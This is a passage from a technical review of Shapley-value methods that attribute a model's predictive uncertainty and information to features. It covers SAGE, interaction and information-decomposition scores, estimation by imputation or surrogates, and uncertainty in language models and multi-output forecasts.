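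In the noisy-switch example, X1 adds 0.189 bits if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so it scores 0.344. X2 adds 0 bits if it comes first and 0.311 if it comes second, so it scores 0.156.

### Two local games with the same average

The information-gain and divergence games gave X1 and X2 opposite signs at the input (1,1). Averaged over all inputs, however, the scores from both games equal those of the mutual-information game.

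In the information-gain game, the marginal contribution at x is H(Y | x_S) − H(Y | x_S, x_j). Its average over inputs is

H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_S, X_j) = I(Y; X_j | X_S)

In the divergence game, the marginal contribution is the average of log p(Y | x_S, x_j) − log p(Y | x_S), with Y drawn from the full prediction p(Y | x). Drawing x from the population and then Y from p(Y | x) is the same as drawing both from their joint distribution. Over such draws, −log p(Y | X_S) averages to H(Y | X_S), so the marginal contribution averages to the same difference of entropies, H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_S, X_j). Shapley values are linear in the marginal contributions, so the scores also agree on average.

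The four inputs of the noisy switch are equally likely, and the local scores depend only on X2, so the averages (in bits) are easy to check:

| Game | X1 if X2 = 0 | X1 if X2 = 1 | X1 average | X2 if X2 = 0 | X2 if X2 = 1 | X2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.792 | −0.104 | 0.344 | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.156 |
| Information gain | 0.594 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.406 | −0.094 | 0.156 |

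Someone who knows only that X1 = 1 can't tell whether the input is (1,0) or (1,1). In the information-gain game, learning X1 first adds 0.189 bits at both inputs. In the divergence game, it adds 0.585 bits at (1,0) and subtracts 0.208 bits at (1,1), which average to 0.189. The two games distribute the same total information differently among inputs that look the same to someone with partial knowledge.

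Global scores therefore can't be used to choose between the two local games. The log-loss game also has the same average if one averages over outcomes as well as inputs. The averaged-entropy game's scores instead average to zero for every feature, because the model's expected entropy over the population is the same whichever features are known.

### SAGE and the model's loss

Computing mutual information requires the true probabilities, but in practice there is usually only a model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a game that uses the model's errors. Their method, SAGE, defines the coalition value as the reduction in expected loss when the model can use the features in S:

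v_f(S) = E[ loss(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ loss(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here f_S is the model's prediction after conditional removal of the features outside S, and f_∅ is its prediction with no features.

Suppose that the loss is cross-entropy, another name for log loss, and that the model outputs the true probabilities p(Y | x). Averaging these over the absent features gives p(Y | x_S), which is the best possible prediction from x_S. A model that is optimal with all the features is therefore optimal for every coalition. Its expected loss is H(Y | X_S), so

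v_f(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S)

and SAGE is the mutual-information game. With squared error, the same steps lead to a variance-based score.

For a model that isn't optimal, the expected loss is larger than H(Y | X_S) by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones. The coalition value becomes

v_f(S) = I(Y; X_S) − E[ KL( p(Y | X_S) || f_S(X_S) ) ] + KL( p(Y) || f_∅ )

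The last term is the same for every S, so it doesn't affect the scores. SAGE then measures the information in the features minus the loss from the model's mistakes in using it.

If a model of the noisy switch ignores X2 and always gives a 75% chance that Y equals X1, its SAGE scores are 0.189 bits for X1 and 0 for X2. Neither score includes the 0.311 bits that depend on knowing both features. If the model gives a 99% chance instead, the score of X1 falls to −0.672 bits, because relying on X1 with that much confidence gives worse predictions than using no features. Covert and colleagues suggest using such falls to find faulty data. When they shifted the month column of a bank's marketing records by one, that feature's score dropped well below its usual level.

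SAGE's "model-based" predictive power differs from "universal" predictive power, which uses the best possible predictor for each group of features. With cross-entropy loss, a group's universal predictive power is its mutual information with the target, regardless of the model being explained. Estimating it directly requires training a new model for every group.

In practice, SAGE departs further from mutual information because Covert and colleagues used marginal removal in their experiments, which they acknowledge changes the game. The total stays the same, but the scores lose their link to information even for an optimal model. When two features are identical, marginal removal gives all the credit to the one the model uses, so two equally accurate models can have opposite scores even though the information in the data is the same.

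To test whether the scores summarise predictive power, Covert and colleagues drew thousands of random feature groups from each of five datasets and retrained a model on each group. They then correlated the models' performance with the sum of the included features' scores. For SAGE, the correlation was 0.99 on the bank data, at least 0.95 on the bicycle-rental and credit data, 0.86 on the breast-cancer data and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Scoring each feature by how well it predicts on its own did nearly as well on the first three datasets, slightly better on breast cancer (0.87) and equally badly on the digits. Considering every group therefore helped little in this test, and for the digit images, summing scores assigned to 784 individual pixels was a poor way to estimate how well a set of pixels predicts.

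### Copies and complements

One score per feature has a more basic limitation, which remains even with exact probabilities. Consider two cases in which the features together carry one bit about Y:

- In the copy case, X1 and X2 are copies of the same fair bit, and Y equals that bit. Either feature alone reveals Y, so v is 1 for each feature and 1 for both.
- In the XOR case, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature alone says anything about Y, so v is 0 for each feature and 1 for both.

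A copy adds 1 bit if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, while an XOR feature adds 0 bits if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Both average to half a bit, so all four features have the same score. The local scores don't distinguish copies from XOR features either, since they are half a bit for each feature at every input in both the information-gain game and the divergence game.

Removing one copy of a duplicated feature loses no information, but removing one XOR feature loses all of it, so scores of this kind are unreliable for choosing which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey give the same warning, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that how to treat shared information depends on the purpose. Someone selecting features should count it as redundant, but someone interpreting a model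 may want to credit every feature that carries the signal.

Copies can also change the scores of other features. Adding a third feature that duplicates X1 to the XOR case raises the score of X2 from 1/2 to 2/3, because X2 completes the pair whenever X1 or its copy comes before it. X1 and its copy get 1/6 each, so X2 now looks four times as important as X1, even though neither X2 nor Y has changed.

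An interaction index separates the two original cases. For two features, it is the value of the pair minus the values of its members:

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The index is −1 for the copies (1 − 1 − 1), +1 for XOR (1 − 0 − 0) and +0.311 for the noisy switch. With more features, the usual version averages this difference over groups of the remaining features.

Partial information decomposition, a framework that Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, explains why the index works and where it fails. It splits the information from two features into redundancy (Red), which either feature provides alone, unique information (U1 and U2), which only one of them provides, and synergy (Syn), which requires both. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) sets out which parts belong to which mutual information:

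I(Y; X1) = Red + U1

I(Y; X2) = Red + U2

I(Y; X1, X2) = Red + U1 + U2 + Syn

Putting these into the Shapley formula gives X1 a score of

U1 + (Red + Syn) / 2

The score thus adds redundancy and synergy, while the interaction index is Syn − Red. The index can identify pure redundancy or pure synergy, but it can miss a mixture because the two cancel. Suppose Y consists of two bits. Both features contain a copy of the first, and the second is the XOR of two further bits, one in each feature. Redundancy and synergy are both 1, so the index is 0. The index is also 0 if Y consists of two independent bits, one from each feature, with no redundancy or synergy. The Shapley scores are 1 bit per feature in both cases. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the same limitation in O-information, which also measures only the balance of synergy and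 redundancy.

The three equations have four unknowns, so redundancy has to be defined separately. A common choice is the smaller of I(Y; X1) and I(Y; X2). For the two independent bits, that gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the features share no information. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and none has all the properties they want.

Other decompositions start from the loss in performance when one feature is removed. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split this loss into the feature's standalone contribution, a part due to interactions and a part due to dependence between features. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) argues that the dependence part still mixes redundancy with synergy. Dependence can create synergy. For example, if X1 is Y plus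 noise and X2 is that noise, X2 alone carries no information about Y, but subtracting it from X1 recovers Y exactly.

### Credit for sets of features

Another approach gives sets of features their own scores. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) treats {X1}, {X2} and {X1, X2} as three separate players. The pair can join a coalition only after both its members have joined, so its score measures what it adds beyond them.

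The coalition value is the information available to someone who knows only how the features are distributed and how Y relates to each set in the coalition. The calculation uses the highest-entropy joint distribution that matches the true one in those respects, which has no dependence beyond what the known relations require. The coalition value is the KL divergence from this distribution to one in which the features and Y each keep their own distribution but are independent of each other. It rises from zero, when none of the relations are known, to I(Y; X), when all of them are.

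Each player's score is its average marginal contribution over all permitted orders. Faigle and Kern devised this version of the Shapley value in 1992 for games that restrict the order in which players can join. With two features there are two permitted orders, and the pair comes last in both.

In the noisy-switch example, knowing how Y relates to X1 provides 0.189 bits. Knowing how Y relates to X2 adds nothing, whichever relationship is considered first. The remaining 0.311 bits go to the pair, whereas the ordinary Shapley value splits them between X1 and X2. The table compares this result with five standard examples, four of which appear above. In the AND example, Y is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1.

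| Example | Shapley scores of X1, X2 | Interaction index | Set scores of {X1}, {X2}, {X1, X2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one bit | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| XOR | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Two independent bits | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| One copied bit and one XOR bit | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| AND | 0.406, 0.406 | +0.189 | 0.406, 0.406, 0 |
| Noisy switch | 0.344, 0.156 | +0.311 | 0.189, 0, 0.311 |

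The set scores distinguish copies from XOR, and also distinguish the two cases with an interaction index of 0, but they have no term for redundancy. Whether two features share one bit or carry two independent bits, the set scores split the total equally between the single features and assign nothing to the pair, so only the totals differ. The interaction index separates those two cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the set scores.

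AND is harder to interpret because the pair of features scores zero, even though both are needed to predict with certainty that Y is 1. The score is zero because the separate relations already determine the whole distribution. We know from them that Y is never 1 when either feature is 0, and that Y is 1 a quarter of the time, exactly as often as both features are 1. "Synergy" in this method therefore means a dependence that the separate relations don't determine, which is narrower than needing both features to make a prediction.

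Ay and colleagues prove that the set scores are never negative, sum to the total information and treat the features symmetrically. When Y is a list of all the features, sets of two or more score zero. Ay and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that, with three or more features, no partial information decomposition can keep every term non-negative, satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and also give the expected zero synergy when Y lists two features. The counterexample has two independent bits, a third that is their XOR, and a Y that lists all three. In this example, the set scores are 2/3 of a bit for each feature and zero for every larger set. Ay and colleagues avoid the impossibility only because they don't try to measure redundancy.

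With three or more features, these properties no longer determine the scores uniquely. Ay and colleagues give every permitted order equal weight and justify this with one of Faigle and Kern's axioms. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) shows that any other set of probabilities for the orders also produces non-negative scores with the right total. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail. One splits each coalition's additional value equally among its highest-ranking players, those not contained in another of its players. It can give negative scores even in games where adding a player never lowers the coalition's value.

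The main obstacle to using set scores is the amount of computation they require. Two features produce 6 permitted coalitions, three produce 20, four produce 168, five produce 7,581 and six produce 7,828,354, whereas an ordinary Shapley value for six features needs only 64. The number of permitted orders rises from 2 with two features to 48 with three and at least 1.5 million with four. Most coalition values also require a numerical optimisation over the full joint distribution, which someone must know or estimate first. Kroupa and colleagues conclude that sampling seems unavoidable. The exact method is practical for a handful of discrete features, but not for the dozens or hundreds in a typical machine-learning model.

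## How are information-theoretic scores computed, and how have they performed?

The noisy switch has only four inputs and known probabilities, so its scores can be computed exactly. Scores for a real model have to be estimated, which takes four steps: measuring the model's uncertainty at a complete input, handling absent features, choosing which coalitions to evaluate, and averaging the marginal contributions with the Shapley weights.

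### Measuring the uncertainty of one prediction

Putting a classifier's predicted class probabilities into the entropy formula gives the plug-in entropy. Errors in those probabilities affect the entropy, so an overconfident classifier has a low plug-in entropy even where it is often wrong.

Many regression models output only a best guess. For these, Watson and colleagues train a second model on the first model's squared errors to estimate the variance of the outcome around the guess. If the outcome is roughly normally distributed, its entropy can be calculated from this variance. Other models generate random samples of the outcome, and Koenen and colleagues estimate entropy from these in several ways. One uses the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbours, since tightly packed samples mean low entropy. Another fits a normal distribution to the samples, which takes little compute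 but is biased if the outcome is skewed or has heavy tails.

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the outcome, called aleatoric, or from the model's limited knowledge, called epistemic. An ensemble of models offers a way to separate the two:

total = entropy of the members' average prediction

aleatoric = average entropy of the members' separate predictions

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose one member gives an outcome a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty because their predictions differ. If both had given 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. The members can be the trees of a random forest, or repeated runs of one neural network with random units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

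Shapley values are linear, so a feature's score for total uncertainty is the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic scores. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have challenged this way of splitting entropy, but they keep it because it is standard for ensembles.

### Averaging before or after taking the entropy

For the averaged-entropy game, the full model is enough. One keeps the known feature values x_S, draws K sets of values for the absent features, runs the model on each completed input and averages the resulting entropies:

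v_H*(S, x) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k h(x_S, x_rest^(k))

Existing programs for ordinary Shapley values can compute the scores if given h, the chosen uncertainty estimate, in place of the model's output.

The information-gain and divergence games require p(Y | x_S) for every coalition. If the outcome has a few possible values, one can compute this distribution from the same completed inputs, but one has to average the predictions before taking the entropy. In the noisy switch with only X2 = 0 known, the predictions are 0 and 1. Averaging their entropies gives 0 bits, but averaging the predictions first gives 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

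Averaging first gives p(Y | x_S) only under conditional removal, and it underestimates entropy on average when there are few draws. With two random draws of X1 in this example, there is a 50% chance that both are the same, which makes the estimated entropy 0 instead of the true 1 bit. The estimate therefore averages 0.5 bits.

The divergence game can fail completely. At the input (1,0), Y is certain to be 1. If both draws of X1 are 0, which happens a quarter of the time, the estimated probability of Y = 1 is zero and the divergence is infinite.

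For continuous outcomes, the averaged prediction is a mixture of distributions, and the entropy of a mixture usually has no simple formula. Koenen and colleagues call the distributions for separate coalitions intractable and use the averaged-entropy game instead, as Watson and colleagues do.

### Imputation, retraining and surrogates

Imputation means drawing values for the absent features. Under conditional removal, it requires a model of how the features vary together. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) compare imputation with two approaches that avoid drawing values.

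The first approach is to train a separate model for each coalition S of features. A regression that predicts h(X) from the features in S, with squared error as its loss, learns the average of h given those features. This average is the coalition's value in the averaged-entropy game. Training each model to predict the outcome's probabilities gives p(Y | x_S) instead. Eight features require 254 models, not counting the empty and full coalitions.

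The second approach trains one surrogate model for all coalitions. Its input contains the feature values, with absent ones set to zero, and flags marking which are absent. With three features, each row of data becomes six training rows, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones. The number of rows roughly doubles with each extra feature, so in practice one trains on a random sample of them. SHAP-KL uses a surrogate to estimate its partial predictions.

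Training a separate model for each coalition has usually been the most accurate approach, but it takes too long with neural networks. Olsen and Christensen avoid this with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training.

One simulation used eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training rows and 250 inputs to explain. As expected, imputation methods that assumed a normal distribution did best, but they did notably worse when the features were not normally distributed. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method and outperformed flexible imputation methods when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. These results are for ordinary prediction scores. They should be a fair guide for the averaged-entropy game, which has the same form, but are little help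 in judging how well the methods estimate p(Y | x_S).

A surrogate's scores may also describe the surrogate better than they describe the original model. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, tested this on game-playing agents, for which they could calculate exact scores. One of their Shapley games concerns the variance in the result that remains when the agent sees the whole board. For this game, in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, scores from a separately trained surrogate had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with the exact ones. Scores from an agent trained from the start to handle hidden squares reached 0.69. Against a stronger opponent, the figures were 0.59 and 0.85. The better agent had more parameters, but enlarging a simpler agent to a similar size did not close the gap.

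### Choosing the coalitions

Even if each coalition's value could be estimated without error, there would be too many coalitions to evaluate. Watson and colleagues cite a proof that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for many common models, even if the features are independent. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody has a fast general method for that.

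With 40 features, each feature can join about 550 billion coalitions. Watson and colleagues point out that just over 0.1% of these, the ones with at most 9 or at least 30 members, carry half of the total Shapley weight. Every coalition size has the same total weight, but there are fewer very small and very large coalitions, so each one counts for more. Watson and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to greater weight on extreme sizes. Using only these coalitions would still mean evaluating nearly 600 million of them, which limits the savings, and covering 90% of the weight takes more than half of all coalitions.

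Random sampling is more practical because its error depends on the number of samples and how much the marginal contributions vary, not directly on the number of possible coalitions. Watson and colleagues reduce the variance of the estimates by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, a technique from *Improving KernelSHAP*. They also cite a result that, under certain conditions, the number of sampled coalitions needs to grow only in proportion to the amount of data. Beyond that number, the limited data causes more error than the unsampled coalitions do.

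With 2,000 coalitions, 100 completed inputs for each and 50 dropout runs for each completed input, explaining one prediction takes 10 million runs of the network. Chen and colleagues note that algorithms designed for one type of model are much faster than general ones. Watson and colleagues use two such algorithms in most of their experiments: DeepSHAP, an approximation for neural networks, and TreeSHAP, for models built from decision trees.

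### Tests with known answers

Watson and colleagues use the averaged-entropy game in all their experiments, so the results provide no direct evidence about the information-gain game. Three of the experiments have a known answer.

The first compares imputation methods on four normally distributed features. The outcome is also normal, its mean is a sum of the features with random signs, and the logarithm of its variance is another such sum. The outcome's entropy is therefore a linear function of the features, so there is a formula for the exact scores. If the features are independent, for example, each feature's score is its value times plus or minus 0.72 bits. The researchers evaluated every coalition, so coalition sampling added no error.

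The experiments varied the sample size and the correlation between features, with 50 repetitions of each setting. No imputation method was best in every setting. Most gave scores closer to the exact ones as the sample grew, and methods that modelled the dependence between features did better when the correlation was high. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because it used four normally distributed features and a linear entropy.

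The second experiment asks whether the scores can tell features that affect the mean from features that affect the variance. It adapts the Friedman benchmark, a standard test for regression methods. There are ten independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five determine

Y = 10 sin(πX1X2) + 20(X3 − 0.5)² + 10X4 + 5X5 + noise

The researchers rescaled Y to lie between 0 and 1. They then generated a second outcome, Z, by applying the same formula to X6 to X10, using the rescaled Y as the standard deviation of the noise. The mean of Z therefore depends only on the last five features, and its variance only on the first five.

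They used 2,000 training points to fit one model that predicts Z and a second that predicts the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. For a normal outcome, scores for log variance are twice the entropy scores. On 1,000 test points, the irrelevant features in each model scored close to zero. The table shows the range that contained the middle 90% of a feature's scores, averaged over 50 repetitions. It compares the relevant feature that had the narrowest range with the irrelevant feature that had the widest.

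| Model | Narrowest relevant feature | Widest irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | X8: −1.28 to 2.29 | X2: −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Log variance | X3: −0.23 to 0.30 | X9: −0.05 to 0.13 |

The separation is much clearer for the mean than for the variance, which is harder to learn because each squared error is a very noisy measurement of it. Mistakes in the first model also enlarge the errors, which can make a feature that affects only the mean seem to affect the variance. Watson and colleagues use ranges like these to test whether a feature's scores concentrate around zero.

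The third experiment uses the same benchmark with 5,000 training points and deletes a growing share of the feature values at random. Someone deciding which missing values to buy would want the features that affect the variance ranked first. The researchers ranked features by score size and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a relevant feature ranks above an irrelevant one. With half of the values missing, the AUC was 0.682, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The ranking is still informative, but about a third of the comparisons come out in the wrong order, which hardly supports the researchers' description of it as reliable in all trials.

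### Perturbed data and illustrations

Watson and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify a feature they had altered, although the correct scores were unknown. They took four public datasets (BreastCancer, Diabetes, Ionosphere and Sonar), trained a model with 50 trees on 80% of each, and added a little random noise to one feature in the remaining 20%. The altered feature's scores became strongly positive or negative, which correctly identified the source of the change. The results are plots for one randomly chosen feature per dataset, so they show that the method can find a changed feature but not how often it does. They also include no comparison with ordinary Shapley values.

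The experiments on images and text are only illustrations. For images, the researchers trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits that people often confuse: 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. They estimated uncertainty from 50 dropout runs. The upper loop of a 9 and the hook of a 7 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small lower loop of an 8 increased it. The aleatoric scores formed no clear pattern.

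For text, they applied the language model BERT to about 50,000 film reviews and showed two for which the model's sentiment prediction was uncertain. A sentence calling the film "not Great Cinema" but entertaining raised the uncertainty in one review, and "laughing and crying" raised it in the other. These explanations are plausible, but people can find a plausible story for many patterns of highlighted words or pixels. A stronger test would have changed the highlighted parts and measured whether the uncertainty fell.

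### Variance and interval width instead of entropy

Several recent methods replace entropy with another measure of spread. The simplest is variance, which Farhadyar and colleagues split into two parts:

Var(Y | x_S) = Var( E[Y | X] | x_S ) + E[ Var(Y | X) | x_S ]

The first part is the uncertainty about the mean that comes from missing features. The second is the full model's variance averaged over the missing features, so it is the variance version of the averaged-entropy game.

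In the earlier example where Y is normal with mean X and variance Z², the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/3 when neither X nor Z is known. Learning X always reduces the variance by 1/12, and learning Z changes it by Z² − 1/3, so when variance is the coalition value, each feature's score depends only on its own value. These scores are simpler than those of the information-gain game, where X's score also depends on Z, but they miss that joint effect.

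Farhadyar and colleagues also score the entropy of an agent's belief about the hidden squares on a board, which measures uncertainty about the inputs rather than the outcome of the game. The estimated scores had rank correlations with the exact scores of 0.76 and 0.56 in the two versions of tic-tac-toe and 0.59 in a small version of Minesweeper, so the estimates are useful but far from exact even with only 9 or 16 features.

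*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) also uses variance, but it measures the variance of the model's output as the absent features change slightly around the input. If the model in the example outputs its best guess for Y, which is X, then Z scores zero however much it affects the noise. VARSHAP is therefore another way to explain predictions rather than predictive uncertainty.

Gajewski and colleagues argue that variance is the only suitable measure. They start from the requirement that adding a constant to every output should leave the scores unchanged, and claim that any measure meeting it must be an average of some function of the output's distance from its mean. The entropy of a continuous output meets the requirement but does not have that form, so their argument doesn't rule it out. Their experiments compare VARSHAP only with KernelSHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple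 linear model near the input. Across several quality measures, VARSHAP's best versions had an average rank of 3.39 out of eight methods, against 3.74 for KernelSHAP, which did better on some measures of faithfulness to the model.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses the width and endpoints of conformal prediction intervals, which contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. Widths are easier to communicate than bits, but the choice of scale can change a score's sign. In the same example, the width of a 95% interval is proportional to Z, while the entropy depends on log Z. At Z = 0.45, the interval is narrower than average, so averaging the width over absent features would give Z a negative score. The entropy is higher than average, so averaging the entropy instead gives Z a positive score.

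Another approach calculates an ordinary explanation for each member of an ensemble and uses the variance of each feature's scores across members as that feature's contribution to uncertainty. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested this on wine-quality data with eleven features. When they changed the random seed, the rankings from sampled Shapley values had almost no correlation between runs (0.005 and 0.014 for two types of ensemble). Gradient-based methods gave correlations of about 0.97. When they moved a feature far outside its usual range, it tended to fall in the Shapley ranking instead of rising.

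The likely reason is sampling error in each member's scores from the choice of coalitions, which adds to the variance and can hide real disagreement between members. The scores were also nearly equal across the eleven features, as expected if random error dominated. Schiller and colleagues predicted poor results for this combination because the method assumes explanations without random error. The finding shows the risk of using too few coalitions, but it doesn't count against entropy scores, which apply the Shapley calculation once to the ensemble's uncertainty.

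### Language models

For language models, researchers have used players other than input features. In *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to a question and treat each answer as a player. They represent the answers as correlated normal variables, with higher correlations for more similar meanings, and use the entropy of each group of answers as its coalition value. They measure the model's uncertainty by the sum of the scores. By efficiency, this sum equals the joint entropy of all the answers, so it falls towards minus infinity if two answers are nearly identical. Zhu, Jin and colleagues intended their measure to avoid this problem.

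*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) treats the ambiguous phrases in a question as players. The value of a group of phrases is the mutual information between the model's answer and the clarifications of those phrases. The method, ShaQ, uses language models to find the phrases and write possible clarifications. It also uses them to answer the question under every combination of clarifications and group answers that mean the same thing. For smaller groups of phrases, ShaQ averages these answer distributions before taking the entropy. This is practical because a question has only a few ambiguous phrases.

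The averaging assumes that the clarifications are independent, which is doubtful even in the paper's own example, because if "the man in the suit" is a bank robber, then "the bank" is not a riverbank.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether the total score could separate ambiguous from unambiguous inputs. On AmbigQA, a set of questions, ShaQ had an AUC of 0.658, compared with 0.609 for the best competing method and 0.572 for semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning. On AmbiEnt, which tests whether one statement follows from another, ShaQ had an AUC of 0.777 and the best competitor had 0.593. ShaQ's advantage on AmbigQA depended on the language model. When GPT-5.4 mini produced and grouped the answers, an older method that also uses clarifications did slightly better than ShaQ, at 0.646 against 0.636.

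These comparisons are only weak evidence about the Shapley values themselves, because any other division that satisfies efficiency would give the same total. Lee and colleagues used the division in a further experiment, where a language model played a user who rewrites unclear questions. It was guided either by ShaQ's scores for each phrase or by semantic entropy, a single uncertainty score for the whole question. With ShaQ, it changed about one word fewer on average (5.5 rather than 6.5), and the entropy of the answers fell by slightly more (0.039 rather than 0.033).

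## What happens when the model predicts several quantities at once?

Many models predict several outcomes at once, such as electricity demand in each part of the next day. Calculating entropy scores for each outcome separately would miss any feature that changes only how the outcomes vary together.

Suppose that a model predicts two normally distributed outputs, each with a variance of 1. The entropy of each output depends only on its variance, so it is 2.05 bits whatever the correlation ρ between them. The joint entropy, which measures the uncertainty about the pair, does depend on ρ:

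H(Y1, Y2) = H(Y1) + H(Y2) + ½ log(1 − ρ²)

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.92 lowers the joint entropy by 1.35 bits (0.94 nats), because knowing one output now greatly reduces uncertainty about the other. A feature that controls only ρ therefore strongly affects the uncertainty of the whole forecast, but its entropy score is zero for each output.

### Three games and the link between them

Koenen and colleagues extend the averaged-entropy game to outputs Y_1 to Y_m that have a natural order, such as the hours of a day. They define three games, which differ in the entropy they use:

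- The separate game uses H(Y_t | x), the entropy of output t on its own.
- The sequential game uses H(Y_t | Y_1, ..., Y_{t−1}, x), the uncertainty about output t that remains once the earlier outputs are known.
- The joint game uses H(Y_1, ..., Y_m | x), the entropy of the whole list.

As before, each entropy is averaged over the absent features, and a positive score means more uncertainty than average.

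The chain rule of entropy connects the sequential and joint games. The uncertainty about a whole day is the uncertainty about its first hour, plus what remains about the second hour given the first, and so on:

H(Y_1, ..., Y_m | x) = Σ_t H(Y_t | Y_1, ..., Y_{t−1}, x)

This equation holds at every complete input, so it still holds after averaging over the absent features. Since Shapley values are linear, a feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores.

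The separate entropies usually add up to more than the joint entropy, because they count shared uncertainty more than once. The excess is the total correlation:

TC(Y | x) = Σ_t H(Y_t | x) − H(Y_1, ..., Y_m | x)

Singh and Póczos (2017), in *Nonparanormal Information Estimation*, trace the name "total correlation" to a 1960 paper by Watanabe. Total correlation is zero when the outputs are independent given x, and with two outputs it is their mutual information. It can serve as the coalition value of a fourth game. By linearity, a feature's score in that game is the sum of its separate scores minus its joint score. Koenen and colleagues call this score the cross-component attribution.

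To see all the games at work, give the two-output model two independent switches, each on half the time. Switch A raises ρ from 0 to 0.92, and switch B doubles the standard deviation of both outputs. When both are on, the scores in bits are:

| Switch | Y1 alone | Y2 alone | Y2 given Y1 | Joint | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correlation) | 0 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.68 | 0.68 |
| B (spread) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

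The sequential scores depend on the order of the outputs. If Y2 came first, A's −0.68 would go to Y1 instead. That is acceptable for a forecast, where the outputs are ordered in time, but the order would be arbitrary for a model that predicts, say, a patient's weight and blood pressure.

A forecast can have lower joint entropy and still be less useful to someone planning for total demand. When two outputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.92 lowers the joint entropy but increases the variance of the sum from 2 to 3.84, which adds about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the total. At ρ = −0.92, the joint entropy and total correlation are the same as at 0.92, but the variance of the sum is only 0.16. For a question about the total, it is better to apply the averaged-entropy game directly to the total.

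### Do the axioms require separate scores?

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which each coalition's value is a vector with one number per output. It proves that if the four Shapley axioms apply directly to these vectors, each output's scores can depend only on that output's coalition values.

The earlier argument for the uniqueness of the Shapley value also explains this result. In the simple games it starts from, the members of a group share a fixed vector equally instead of the number 1, so no credit moves from one output to another. By linearity, the same holds for all other games.

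Koenen and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why output-by-output methods miss dependence. They avoid the theorem by using the joint entropy as the coalition value, which is a single number, so the ordinary axioms apply. But the theorem is less of an obstacle than they suggest, because it doesn't restrict what the entries of the vector measure. Scoring H(Y1 | x), H(Y2 | x) and the total correlation as three separate entries would satisfy the theorem and still reveal switch A. Biccari and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out joint explanations in general.

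An earlier method, *Shapley Chains* (2023), handles related outputs with a chain of classifiers, in which each prediction becomes an input to the next. The method averages the scores over possible chain orders. It explains the predictions but not their uncertainty.

### Estimating the entropy of a whole forecast

The calculation is easiest for a model that outputs a multivariate normal distribution. Its joint entropy depends only on the covariance matrix Σ(x):

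H(Y_1, ..., Y_m | x) = ½ log[ (2πe)^m det Σ(x) ]

The separate entropies depend only on the variances on the diagonal of Σ. The sequential ones depend on the variance of each output given the earlier ones, which also has a standard formula. These values are exact for the model's distribution, even if real outcomes don't follow it.

Other models predict one step at a time. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) trains a recurrent neural network to predict a distribution for the next value given the previous ones. To forecast further ahead, the model draws a value from this distribution, feeds it back in and repeats. The sequential entropies come from averaging the entropy of each one-step distribution over many sampled paths, and their sum is the joint entropy. The separate entropies are harder to compute. The model's distribution for 6 p.m., for example, is a mixture over every path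 the day could have taken up to then, so again there is no simple formula for its entropy.

If a model provides only sampled paths, Koenen and colleagues suggest three estimators, each with its own bias. The first is the normal fit, which has the bias already described.

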